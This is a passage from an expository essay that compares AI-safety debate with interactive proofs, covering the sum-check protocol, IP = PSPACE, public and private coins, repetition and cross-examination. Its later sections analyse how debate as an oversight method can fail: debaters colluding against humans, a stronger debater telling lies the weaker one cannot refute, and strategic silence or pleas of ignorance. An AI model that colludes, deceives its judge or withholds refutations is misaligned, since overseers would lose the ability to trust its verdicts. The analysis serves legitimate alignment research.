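The verifier does not have the polynomial that needs reducing, so each reduction requires its own round with the prover. In the example, the prover first sends the reduced polynomial X. The verifier checks it against the claim that the formula is true, draws 7, and obtains the claim that the reduced polynomial equals 7 at that point. The prover then sends the unreduced polynomial, X³ − 2X² + 2X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 0 and 1, and the verifier confirms that (1 − 7) × 0 + 7 × 1 = 7. The verifier draws a new number for the same variable, say 3, and computes 27 − 18 + 6 = 15. The next claim is that the unreduced polynomial equals 15 at 3, and the protocol moves on to x2. As before, a false claim leads to another false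 claim unless the prover's polynomial and the correct one agree at the new number.

### The theorem

Katz adds up the errors for a formula with n variables and m three-part brackets. Each quantifier round contributes at most 1/p. The reductions next to the bare formula, where the degree can be as high as 3m, contribute 3m/p each, and there are n of them. Every other reduction contributes 2/p. The total is

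(3mn + n²)/p.

For 100 variables and 300 brackets, this is 100,000/p. The value of the formula is now always 0 or 1, so p no longer has to exceed 2ⁿ. A 20-digit prime makes the error less than one in a hundred trillion. The protocol takes 5,150 rounds, 100 for the quantifiers and 5,050 for the reductions.

Because deciding quantified Boolean formulas is PSPACE-complete, every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. An honest prover always convinces the verifier of a true claim. By choosing a larger prime, the verifier can make the probability of accepting a false claim as small as it likes, whatever strategy the prover uses. *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)* (1990), the conference version of Shamir's paper, already has both the guarantee for honest provers and the public coins.

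The other half of IP = PSPACE is easier to prove and was proved earlier. A machine with polynomial memory can work out the best chance that any prover has of convincing a given verifier. In Katz's description, the machine searches a tree of all possible exchanges, taking the highest value among the continuations where the prover speaks and the average where the verifier speaks. This is the same search as for a debate, with an average over coin tosses in place of Bob's best reply. A single prover facing random questions can therefore settle exactly the same problems as two debaters.

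Later versions use smaller numbers. *Two messages suffice for quantum interactive proof systems* (Liu, November 2026) rewrote the formula so that no polynomial in any round has a degree above 2. For each "and" and "or", Liu adds a variable that selects one of the two sides. An "and" is true if the selected side is true for both selections, and an "or" is true if the selected side is true for at least one. These choices resemble the last moves of the Geography game. With 127 variables, including the added ones, the protocol takes 8,191 rounds, and each number the verifier draws fits into 16 bits. The error is still below 1/4, within the limit of 1/3.

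The number of rounds is harder to reduce. Lund and colleagues point out that if every problem with an interactive proof had one with a fixed number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, meaning that all its levels above some point would be the same. Few theorists believe it does. This obstacle applies to ordinary messages, but Liu proves that two messages are enough for every problem in PSPACE if the prover and verifier can exchange quantum states.

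### The last step

In both versions of the protocol, for counts and for quantified formulas, the verifier relies on the prover until the end, then evaluates P once without help. The last step in the debate was to look up whether the assignment (1, 1, 0) satisfies the formula. Here the verifier evaluated P at (7, 10, 4), which is not an assignment of truth values. Beame and Lowd similarly note that, for permanents, the table the verifier reaches after a random draw need not be part of the original table, and they stress that the protocol depends on this freedom.

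If the verifier drew only 0s and 1s, the d/p limit on its chance of error would become d/2, which is at least 1 when the degree d is 2 or more and so gives no guarantee. In the worked example, the prover's first polynomial is correct at 0 and wrong at 1, so the verifier would miss the error in that round half the time, as it would if it chose halves by coin toss. Drawing from the other 99 numbers as well makes the protocol work, because the false polynomial is wrong at all of them.

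The verifier can evaluate P at 7 because it has the formula itself and can replace each "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. It could not do this with an oracle that answers questions only about 0s and 1s.

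## An opponent's challenge compared with a coin toss

In both protocols, Alice must repeatedly answer challenges to her claims. In debate, she splits a count into two halves, and Bob chooses which half she must defend. In an interactive proof, she sends a polynomial, and coin tosses choose the number at which she must defend it. In *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues interpret IP = PSPACE as the theorem that two debaters can still settle every problem in PSPACE if one of them makes every move at random.

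We can view the same single-prover protocol as a debate by splitting the verifier's work between two parties, Bob and a judge. The prover plays Alice. On his turns, Bob tosses the coins and writes down numbers such as 7, 10 and 4, without looking at what Alice has stated. The judge, who tosses no coins, reads the exchange afterwards, checks the sums and evaluates P.

### Where random challenges fail

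A Bob who chose his moves by tossing coins would do badly in the formula game. Take the formula "for all y1, y2, ..., yn, at least one of the y's is true". It is false, because the y's could all be false. An expert Bob wins by setting every variable to false, but a coin-tossing Bob wins only if every toss comes up false, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. With 100 variables, he could play a billion games per second for the whole age of the universe and would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of winning once.

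Some false formulas are easier for a random Bob. One example is "there exists x1 such that for all x2 and for all x3, (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3)." An expert Bob always wins this game. If Alice opens with x1 = 1, a random Bob wins when x3 comes up 0, and if she opens with x1 = 0, he wins when x2 comes up 0. Either way he wins half the time, so Alice's chance of surviving twenty games is less than one in a million. A verifier could rely on a random Bob only if every false formula gave him similar odds.

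### Games against nature

In 1985, Christos Papadimitriou studied games against a random opponent, which he called games against nature. Condon and colleagues give the example of solitaire Mah-Jongg, in which the shuffle of the hidden tiles takes the place of an opponent. Feigenbaum's *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (1998) describes the problem in Papadimitriou's model as deciding whether Alice has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1/2. Papadimitriou proved that these games, too, capture exactly the problems in PSPACE.

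The formula game shows why a random opponent is good enough for this result. Suppose Bob sets m of the variables by tossing coins. If the formula is true, Alice can win however the coins land. If it is false, then for every strategy of Alice's, at least one of the 2ᵐ possible sequences of tosses beats her, namely the one an expert Bob would have played. Her chance of winning is therefore 1 for a true formula and at most 1 − 2⁻ᵐ for a false one. The dividing line moves to 1/2 if one more coin is tossed at the start and Alice loses on heads. She then wins with probability exactly 1/2 if the formula is true and less than 1/2 if it is false.

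This difference is far too small for a verifier to observe. Even without the extra coin, the verifier would have to watch about 2ᵐ games to expect to see Alice lose once. This is why the definition of an interactive proof requires a gap between 1/3 and 2/3. Feigenbaum calls this requirement "seemingly very stringent", but results by Lund and colleagues and by Shamir showed that it excludes no problem in PSPACE.

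### Making a lie false almost everywhere

Arithmetization creates the gap. The statement "at least one of the y's is true" becomes

1 − (1 − Y1)(1 − Y2)...(1 − Yn),

which is 0 if all the Y's are 0, and 1 for every other combination of 0s and 1s. In the first round, the prover must send the polynomial in Y1 that remains after the quantifiers for y2 to yn. Each "for all" multiplies the values at 0 and 1, so this polynomial is a product of 2ⁿ⁻¹ factors, one for each combination of the later variables. Every factor with a 1 among those variables equals 1, and the factor in which they are all 0 equals Y1. The correct polynomial is therefore just Y1.

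The values of the polynomial Y1 at 0 and 1 multiply to 0, so the formula is false. A prover that claims it is true needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 multiply to 1, and the simplest choice is the constant 1. But that constant agrees with Y1 only at 1. If the verifier draws 7, the prover has to defend the claim that the remaining expression equals 1, although it equals 7.

Suppose the prover also sends the constant 1 in every later round. It ends by claiming that the full expression equals 1 at the numbers drawn, which is true only if one of those numbers is 1. With three variables, arithmetic modulo 101, and draws of 7, 10 and 4, the verifier computes 1 − (−6)(−9)(−3) = 163, which is 62 modulo 101, and rejects.

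Other false polynomials don't improve the prover's chances. The correct polynomial in every round has degree at most 1, so a false one of the same degree agrees with it at no more than one number. The prover therefore escapes detection with probability at most n/p, which is about 1 in 10,000 for 100 variables and a prime near a million. In the original game, the lie showed at only one of the 2ⁿ combinations of values, so finding it took an expert Bob. With 100 variables, random challenges had only a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of exposing the false formula. After arithmetization, they expose it more than 99.9% of the time, so coin tosses can replace Bob.

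The result also translates back into a formula game. Feigenbaum states that any claim in PSPACE can be turned into a formula for which Alice is certain to win against coin tosses if the claim is true, while her chance of winning shrinks almost exponentially in the number of variables if it is false. Even a very rough estimate of Alice's chances in such games is therefore as hard to compute as anything in PSPACE.

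### Why neither model goes beyond PSPACE

Both models are in PSPACE because a polynomial-space machine can evaluate them with the same search of the tree of possible exchanges. The machine scores a finished exchange 1 if Alice wins and 0 otherwise, then works backwards, taking the maximum where Alice moves, the minimum where an expert Bob moves and the average where coins decide the move.

In the game with "there exists x1 such that for all x2 and for all x3", each of Alice's two openings leads to four finished games, two worth 1 and two worth 0. The game is therefore worth 0 to Alice against an expert, who picks the moves that minimize her score, and 1/2 on average against an opponent who picks moves by tossing coins.

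An exchange of 100 moves, each 100 bits long, has a tree with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ branches, but the machine explores them one at a time. It stores the current line of play, which takes 10,000 bits, and the best value found so far at each of the 100 moves. Storing averages takes more space than storing best values. If half the moves are made up of coin tosses, one per bit, there are 5,000 tosses, so every probability is a whole number divided by 2⁵⁰⁰⁰. A running total takes about 5,000 bits, and 100 of them take about 500,000 bits.

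This method requires both debaters to see everything that has happened. If the judge hides some of Bob's moves from Alice, she must choose the same reply in all the positions she cannot tell apart, so the machine can no longer maximise at each position separately. Feigenbaum reports that when debaters see only part of the exchange but remember all they have seen, debates of polynomial length capture EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Theorists believe EXP is larger than PSPACE.

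### What happens without coins

If the verifier in a single-prover protocol tosses no coins, its questions depend only on the claim and the prover's earlier answers. The prover can therefore work out every question in advance and hand over a transcript of the whole conversation. The verifier checks that the questions are the ones it would have asked and that the conversation ends in acceptance. If the claim is false, no such transcript exists. The transcript is thus a short proof of the kind that defines NP, so a single prover without random questions can settle only problems in NP, as Goldreich and Leshkowitz note in *On Emulating Interactive Proofs with Public Coins* (2016). In the two-ball example, a verifier that swapped the balls on a fixed schedule would learn nothing, because a prover that knew the schedule could answer correctly even if the balls were identical.

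A few coin tosses would not take the protocol beyond NP. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible outcomes, and the prover could write down its replies to all of them. The same is true if the number of tosses grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n, because the number of outcomes is still polynomial in n. The sum-check protocol uses far more tosses, at least 10,000 with 100 variables and a prime of about 100 bits.

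The verifier in a debate tosses no coins, so removing randomness does not weaken debate. Even if Alice can predict exactly what an expert Bob will say, she cannot replace the debate with a script of both parts, because the verifier cannot recompute Bob's moves and so cannot tell whether she has written him weak ones. In a single-prover proof without coins, by contrast, the verifier can recognise a false script by recomputing its own questions.

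How much a single prover gains from the coins depends on whether NP equals PSPACE, which is an open question. If they were equal, a written proof would suffice for every problem in PSPACE. Theorists believe that NP is smaller, but nobody has proved it.

### Secret coins and public coins

Theorists call hidden coin tosses, like those in the two-ball test, private coins, and openly announced ones, like those in the sum-check protocol, public coins. The standard example of a private-coin protocol concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of their points. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles are not isomorphic, although both graphs have six points with two lines at each point.

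A relabelling that turns one graph into the other proves that they are isomorphic. Nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that they are not, but a prover can convince a verifier by answering questions. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, give the protocol for graphs with n points:

1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random and shuffles the names of its points. It does this n times and sends the prover the n shuffled graphs.
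2. The prover says which original each of them came from.
3. The verifier accepts if all n answers are right.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are, a shuffled copy of one looks just like a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover has to guess, and all n guesses are right with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For six points, this is 1/64.

A verifier with a polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism would not need a prover. No such algorithm is known for general graphs, though *Deterministic n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) came closer in November. The exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows with the logarithm of n, while the exponent in the best previous explicit bound grew with the square of that logarithm.

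Two debaters can settle whether two graphs are isomorphic in one move. If Alice wrongly claims that they are not, Bob presents a relabelling that turns one graph into the other, and the verifier checks it. If she is right, no such relabelling exists. The verifier doesn't need to toss coins or keep secrets, but Bob must be able to find the relabelling when there is one.

The single-prover protocol fails if the prover sees the verifier's coins, because the prover then knows which graph the verifier picked. In 1986, however, Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed how to replace any interactive proof with one that uses only public coins. In their method, the prover shows that a certain set is large.

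Each graph made by shuffling the names in the hexagon or the two triangles is paired with each of its symmetries, the relabellings that leave it unchanged. The hexagon has 60 different shuffled versions with 12 symmetries each, which gives 720 pairs. The two triangles have 10 versions with 72 symmetries each, which also gives 720, so the full set contains 1,440 pairs. If the two graphs were isomorphic, both would produce the same 720 pairs. In general, for graphs with n vertices, the set has 2 × n! members if the graphs are not isomorphic and n! if they are.

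For large graphs the verifier cannot count the pairs, but it can estimate their number with a hash function, a rule that scatters them over a fixed number of slots as if at random. Suppose there are 2,880 slots. The verifier publicly draws a hash function and a slot, and the prover must present a pair that lands in that slot, along with a relabelling that shows which original the graph came from. With 1,440 pairs, the expected number in the slot is 1/2, and the chance that the slot contains at least one is at least 3/8, since two pairs sometimes land there together. With 720 pairs, that chance is at most 1/4. The prover sees the draws but cannot add pairs to the set, so the verifier can distinguish the two cases by repeating the test with new draws and counting the prover's successes.

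For other protocols, the set contains the coin sequences that make the original verifier accept, and the prover shows that there are many of them. In Goldreich and Leshkowitz's description of a round, the prover groups the original verifier's possible messages by the number of accepting coin sequences consistent with each. The new verifier picks the group that accounts for the most sequences, and the two parties draw a message from it at random. A dishonest prover can gain by lying about the sizes of the other groups, so the original protocol needs a wide gap between true and false claims. In Goldwasser and Sipser's version, the gap can shrink in each round by a factor that grows with the number of coins. Goldreich and Leshkowitz reduce this to a constant factor by drawing the group at random, in proportion to its claimed number of accepting sequences.

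The whole conversion adds at most two rounds. However, it can increase an honest prover's running time by more than a polynomial factor, according to *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* (Arnon and Rothblum, 2021).

With public coins, a single prover, like a debater, knows everything that has happened and has to commit itself before it learns the next challenge.

### A fixed number of rounds

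The two models differ when the number of rounds is fixed, whatever the length of the question. Each additional move lets a debate settle questions one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, unless the hierarchy collapses, but a single prover gains nothing from rounds beyond the first exchange. László Babai and Shlomo Moran showed how to halve the number of rounds in a public-coin proof, and a few halvings reduce any fixed number to one random challenge and one reply. Because each halving makes the messages longer, the method does not work for the sum-check protocol, whose number of rounds grows with the number of variables. Take the claim that a formula has no satisfying assignment. A debate can settle it in one move, in which Bob presents a satisfying assignment if there is one. No single-prover protocol with a fixed number of rounds can settle all such claims unless the hierarchy collapses.

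## Completeness and soundness in the two models

Debate and single-prover proofs settle the same problems, but their guarantees hold under different conditions. Writing out the quantifiers shows where they differ.

| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Single prover | There exists a prover P that makes the verifier accept with probability above 2/3. | For every prover P′, the verifier accepts with probability below 1/3. |
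| Debate | There exists an Alice A who wins against every Bob B′. | There exists a Bob B who wins against every Alice A′. |

The models differ only when the claim is false. The single-prover guarantee then holds against every prover, including those that make mistakes and those with unlimited computing power, but the debate guarantee holds only if Bob plays B or another winning strategy.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define a debate protocol as three programs: the debaters A and B, and the verifier. They let any other program replace the debater on the false side, but never both debaters at once. The definition therefore gives no guarantee for a debate in which neither debater follows its program.

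The order of the quantifiers also matters. If there exists a B that beats every A′, then one strategy works against all liars. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) guarantees only that for every A′ there exists a B that beats it, so B may depend on A′.

### What a verdict establishes

When a single prover passes, the verifier has strong evidence for the claim, whatever the prover's aims or skill. In the example modulo 101, a false total passes with probability at most 4/101. However, the verifier must count failed attempts. If a prover with a 4% chance of passing can start again after every rejection, it has about a 64% chance of passing at least once in 25 attempts.

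A rejection does not prove that the claim is false. Suppose the prover in the two-ball test wrongly answers that the verifier swapped the balls. The balls may be identical, but the prover may also be colour-blind or have answered wrongly on purpose. In the sum-check protocol, an honest prover always passes, so a rejection shows that the prover departed from the protocol. The claimed total may still be correct, because the prover could have made an arithmetic mistake while defending it.

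The reliability of a debate's verdict depends on how well the loser argues. A win for Alice is good evidence for her claim if Bob would have beaten her had it been false, and a win for Bob is good evidence against it if Alice could have defended it had it been true. In the table below, a debater argues well if it wins whenever it has a winning strategy.

| Who argues | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
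| Single prover, honest and capable | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects, except with small probability |
| Single prover, dishonest or weak | Verifier may reject | Verifier rejects, except with small probability |
| Debate, both argue well | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| Debate, only Alice argues well | Alice wins | Alice may win |
| Debate, only Bob argues well | Bob may win | Bob wins |
| Debate, both argue badly | Either may win | Either may win |
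| Debate, the two collude | The side they choose wins | The side they choose wins |

A dishonest debater does not make the verdict wrong as long as its opponent argues well. But Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a correct verdict does not limit what else the transcript conveys, because a debater can often choose among several winning arguments.

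If both debaters argue badly, the verdict is correct exactly when they make an even number of mistakes in total. A mistake is a move that turns a winning position into a losing one, so only the side that is currently winning can make one, and each mistake puts the other side in the winning position. In the debate over the false total of 5, Bob would make a mistake by choosing the half with x1 = 0, where Alice's count of 2 is correct. If Alice then split that 2 into 1 and 1 instead of 0 and 2, both of her new counts would be false, and Bob would be winning again. The verifier cannot count the mistakes, because it would need to know the true counts to recognise them.

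Colluding debaters can produce the same transcript as careless ones, because the transcript doesn't show whether Bob chose the wrong half by mistake or on purpose.

### When a prover fails or refuses

Kol and Raz (2014) define both models in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*. In each, a verifier must determine whether a circuit, a fixed network of logical operations, outputs 0 or 1 on a given input. With a single prover, the verifier gets either the correct value or no answer, except with a small probability of error, whatever the prover does. If the prover is truthful, the verifier always gets the correct value. With two competing provers, the verifier gets the correct value with high probability as long as one prover is truthful, whatever the other does.

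A lone prover can thus withhold an answer, but it has little chance of getting the verifier to accept a wrong one. Its refusal is not evidence against the claim, since it can also refuse when the claim is true. To establish that a claim is false, the verifier needs a proof of the opposite claim. Such a proof always exists for problems in PSPACE, because a machine needs no extra memory to swap its yes and no answers. In the counting example, a prover could show that 5 is wrong by proving that the total is 4, but only if it is willing to do so.

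In a debate, one uncooperative party cannot block the answer. If Bob stays silent while Alice defends a true claim, she wins, and the verdict is correct. But silence counts as a concession whatever the reason for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that once the models are in use, people should trust Alice's output as long as Bob does not point out a flaw. The record would then be the same whether Bob overlooked a flaw or searched thoroughly and found none.

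Two proposals allow a debate to end without a yes or a no. In one, by Condon and colleagues, the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen bits of the debate and may answer that it does not know who won, but it must never name the wrong winner. They show that these debates also decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. The guarantee still assumes the best possible play, so a "don't know" answer allows for an unlucky choice of bits but does not indicate that the debaters were weak.

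Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that a question is too hard. For example, Alice might claim that a game will last too long for a 100-move debate to settle. She and Bob then play, and her admission of ignorance stands unless Bob wins within 100 moves. The judge should reward such admissions only when the debater can defend them, because otherwise Alice could plead ignorance on every question. Irving and colleagues note that people would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too often. People might not notice if Alice should have admitted ignorance and Bob could not show it.

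### What repetition can repair

An honest prover always passes the sum-check protocol, so a verifier can repeat it and require success in every run. In the example modulo 101, five runs with new random numbers each time reduce the maximum chance that a false total passes from 4/101 to about one in ten million. The chances multiply because the 4/101 limit holds in every run, whatever the prover has learned from earlier ones.

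If an honest prover sometimes fails, the verifier takes a majority vote over repeated runs. With acceptance probabilities of 2/3 for true claims and 1/3 for false ones, 500 runs bring both kinds of error below one in a trillion. The runs can also happen in parallel. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a protocol in which running σ copies at once reduces the error to 2^−σ. The number of rounds stays the same, but communication and both parties' running times grow by a factor of σ.

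Repeating a debate may not make the verdict more reliable. If neither debater uses randomness or learns from the previous debate, they will make the same moves again. If Bob misjudged the two halves of Alice's count the first time, he will misjudge them every time, and the verdict will still be wrong.

If Bob instead chooses halves by tossing coins, he finds the error behind Alice's false total of 5 with probability 1/8. He would win a majority of 25 such debates with a probability of only about 2 in a million. Majority voting favours whichever side is more likely to win each debate, so here it makes the false verdict almost certain.

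A stricter rule would require Alice to win all 25 debates. Bob would then expose the false total about 96% of the time. An Alice who never errs would always pass with a true total, but an Alice who wins 95% of her debates on true claims would have about a 72% chance of losing at least one of the 25. With 100 variables, 25 debates are too few anyway, because Bob's chance of exposing a false total in a single debate could be as low as 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

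Bob's odds are much better when Alice's claim does not depend on a few details. In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so she must be wrong about at least one sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted as support. If Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of exposing her. Over 20 debates, the probability that he fails every time is at most about 0.3%. If Alice had instead claimed 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single wrong paper could have made the claim false, and Bob might have had to check all 50 to find it.

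Repetition therefore helps Bob if he looks for the error and has a fair chance of finding it. If he does not contest the claim at all, his chance is zero however many times the debate is repeated.

### Will anyone argue for the truth?

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They regard this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. The PSPACE theorem does not need the claim, because it assumes Bob has unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, so it matters how hard the refutation is to find.

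Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes both AI systems have the right incentives and equal abilities, and that one of them is truthful. They worry most about the assumption of truthfulness.

Kol and Raz's guarantee holds even if the verifier cannot tell which debater is truthful. They suggest sending a computation to two competing cloud companies, so that the customer gets the right answer if at least one company is reliable. A customer who uses only one company gets an answer only if that company cooperates.

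The assumption also reduces the verifier's work. The single-prover protocol that Kol and Raz build on needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to the circuit's depth, the length of its longest chain of operations. With competing provers, one round is enough, and the amount of communication is similar. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, find a similar benefit when a verifier must choose the better of two models that it cannot inspect. With two provers, only one of them honest, the verifier can choose far more accurately than it could with a single prover and comparable resources.

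A second reply is that the designers need not assume that debaters are truthful by nature, because training may make them so. Debate is a zero-sum game, so Bob gains by exposing Alice's lies. Irving and colleagues also point out that neither debater has to lie, since both may choose the same answer. They hope that training will lead both to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

This reply gives Bob a motive but not the ability. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who do not know in advance how the judge decides. In each round, the debaters see a new question, one proposes an answer, and both argue. They then learn only the verdict, never the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for some problems, debaters who play against each other cannot learn to answer correctly, whereas debaters who cooperate can do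 so after a fixed number of mistakes. A winning strategy may therefore exist that debaters cannot learn by trying to win.

The judge's mistakes make learning even harder. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that cooperating debaters can learn with d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, the debaters must make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, it can limit the mistakes caused by k wrong labels to about k plus a smaller term. These results concern specially constructed problems, so they prove that training by debate can fail, but not how often it would.

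The debater on the true side must be able to carry out its winning strategy, and equal ability is neither sufficient nor always necessary for this. Irving and colleagues agree that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies he cannot refute, and they propose using the same neural network for both debaters. But two copies of one system may both be unable to count the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and Bob would then be no more able than Alice to find the error in her total. Equality is unnecessary in the protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, where an honest debater that runs in polynomial time wins against a liar with unlimited computing power.

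Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers its network computes. They expect this to make deliberate lies easy for the opponent to spot. Bob would still have to refute them in a way the judge could follow.

The zero-sum incentive works only if the debaters care about winning. They cannot both gain from colluding within the game, but they might share an aim outside it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists collusion against humans as a clear way for debate to fail. According to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), debate's guarantees could fail if the two debaters effectively became one agent with a goal other than truthful argument. It also gives a formal test that can rule out such joint agency under certain conditions.

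Irving and colleagues advise against encouraging honesty by rewarding both debaters when both are honest, because nobody has an independent measure of honesty and the debaters could earn the reward by telling consistent lies. They also describe a failure that can happen without collusion. Once both debaters learn to be honest, they have no lies to expose and forget how to expose them. One debater then starts lying again and wins for a while.

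Multi-prover interactive proofs, in which several provers all argue for the same claim, deal with collusion differently. In the protocols that Babai, Fortnow and Lund describe, the provers cannot communicate with one another, so the verifier can question them separately and compare their answers. Soundness holds even if the provers agree on a plan beforehand. Debate cannot use this protection because Bob has to hear Alice's statements to attack them.

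## What the verifier has to read and compute

A verifier does much less work in a debate, where Bob finds the error for it, than with a single prover. For example, the claim might be about how many assignments satisfy a formula with 100 variables and 300 three-literal clauses.

In the sum-check protocol, the verifier needs the formula itself. It draws 100 random numbers of about 100 bits each, which the prover must not be able to predict, and reads one polynomial per round. The degrees of these polynomials add up to at most 900, the number of places where a variable occurs in the formula, so the polynomials have at most 1,000 coefficients in total, or about 100,000 bits. All arithmetic is modulo a 31-digit prime.

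In a debate by halving over the same claim, the verifier tosses no coins. Alice states two counts in each of 100 rounds, and the counts get shorter as the range shrinks, so the exchange takes about 10,000 bits. The verifier does 100 ordinary additions and evaluates the formula for one assignment of 0s and 1s. It needs the formula only for this last step, so any other reliable way of judging a single assignment would also work.

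### Cross-examination

A person would still find reading 10,000 bits tedious. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues pass most of this work to the debaters through cross-examination. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe this idea in *Writeup*, a report on their work at OpenAI in late 2019. After the debate, Alice writes out every step of the computation the verifier would use to pick the winner. Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step.

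Suppose the debaters have played the formula game on "there exists x1 such that for all x2 and for all x3, (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3)". Alice set x1 to 1, and Bob set x2 and x3 to 0. The verifier's computation is a circuit with four gates, each performing one logical operation. Alice has lost, but she writes down values that would make her the winner.

| Gate | Correct value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|
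| 1: x1 or x2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2: not x1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: gate 2 or x3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4: gate 1 and gate 3 | 0 | 1 |

Bob points to gate 3. The verifier reads Alice's values for gates 2 and 3 and Bob's value for x3, sees that "0 or 0" is not 1, and rules for Bob. Gate 4 would have been a bad choice, because its value follows from the values Alice gave for gates 1 and 3.

Alice could have put the lie at a different gate, but she needed one somewhere to claim a win, because if the value of every gate follows from its inputs, the last value is correct too. If she had written only correct values, gate 4 would show 0, and Bob could point to that. If Alice had really won, every gate would be right and Bob would have nothing to point to.

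In a circuit with m gates, a gate number takes log m bits (all logarithms here are to base 2). The verifier reads the gate number, the gate's value and the values of its two inputs, for a total of log m + 3 bits. With four gates this is 5 bits, more than the three moves of the game itself, so the method shortens the verifier's reading only for larger circuits. For the count with 100 variables, a circuit that does the additions, compares the results and evaluates the formula needs roughly 50,000 gates. A gate number then takes 16 bits, and the verifier reads 19 bits instead of 10,000.

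Bob can find the wrong gate in polynomial time by running the circuit himself. His hard task is still the earlier one, choosing the false half of a count. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) also use cross-examination between debaters with limited computing power.

The debaters can also walk backwards through the circuit from its output. At an "and" gate, Bob points to an input that he says is 0, and at an "or" gate, Alice points to one that she says is 1. The walk ends at a variable, which the verifier looks up. The verifier reads one bit more than the depth of the circuit, so it needs at most 12 bits to evaluate the 300 brackets: nine choices by Bob, two by Alice and the variable. But a circuit with n² gates can have depth n, and the verifier then reads about n bits for the walk, compared with only 2 log n + 3 for cross-examination.

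### The smallest number of bits

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits of the input and the debate that a verifier has to read to name the right winner every time. The debate can be any length. If the verifier's circuit has nᶜ gates, cross-examination needs c log n + 3 bits. Every problem in PSPACE has a debate with a polynomial-time verifier, so O(log n) bits are enough for each one.

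The problems with this property are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a class slightly larger than PSPACE. It contains the problems that a machine with polynomial memory can solve when given an advice string of polynomial length that depends only on the input's length. Advice is needed because the definition allows a different verifier for every input length. A verifier that reads a·log n bits can see at most nᵃ different sequences of answers, so an advice string of polynomial length can list what it reads next in each case. The debate also needs only polynomial length, because the debaters can skip any round that the verifier never reads.

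A counting argument gives a lower bound on the number of bits the verifier must read. Suppose the question is whether the number of 1s in the input is even. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so the verifier must be able to reach every bit. Its first read has one possible location, its second has two (depending on the first bit read), its third has four, and so on. With 19 reads it can reach at most 524,287 locations, so an input of a million bits requires at least 20 reads. In general, any problem whose answer depends on all n input bits requires more than log₂ n reads.

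In the method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the number of bits the verifier has to read depends on the size of its circuit. It reads 23 bits if the circuit has a million gates and 43 if it has a trillion. Their conclusion that a million-bit input requires only around 20 queries, whatever the complexity of the problem, gives only the lower bound. It will be hard to settle whether any problem in P needs noticeably more than log n bits. A proof that one needs log n + 6 would imply that its circuits have at least 8n gates, and the best such bound they cite is about 5n.

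Letting the verifier toss coins and err up to a third of the time hardly reduces what it has to read, which is still at least log n − 3 bits, or 17 for a million-bit input. To see why, take two inputs that differ in one bit and have opposite answers. Let Alice play her winning strategy for one input and Bob his winning strategy for the other. The resulting transcript could arise from either input with the truthful side playing well, so the verifier can determine who should win only by reading the differing bit. For any outcome of its coin tosses, a verifier that reads fewer than log n − 3 bits can reach less than an eighth of the input. It therefore cannot separate at least 7/8 of such pairs, and it gets at least 7/16 of the cases wrong, more than the third allowed.

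### Reading a constant number of bits

Condon and colleagues proved in the 1990s that a verifier with O(log n) coin flips can decide every problem in PSPACE by reading only a constant number of bits of the debate. They compare the verifier to a voter who is too busy to follow a debate between two candidates and judges it by a few random sound bites.

Their proof first reduces the number of turns that the verifier reads. The debaters play the formula game, but in every turn a debater writes down all the lines of play that the opponent has raised so far, with a reply to each. The verifier reads the last two turns and evaluates the formula if they share a complete line of play. The losing side will try to stall so that the line stays incomplete. In that case, the verifier also picks an earlier pair of turns at random and checks them against the last two. Only a few turns can make real progress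 without completing the line, and the check exposes stalling in the other turns. With 100 variables and 2,003 turns, Alice gets away with defending a false formula less than 10% of the time.

In the second step, the verifier reads single bits instead of whole turns. The debaters write their turns in an error-correcting code, which makes the encodings of any two different messages differ in a large share of their bits. Alice then adds proofs in the format of the PCP theorem, which lets a verifier check any claim in NP by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits.

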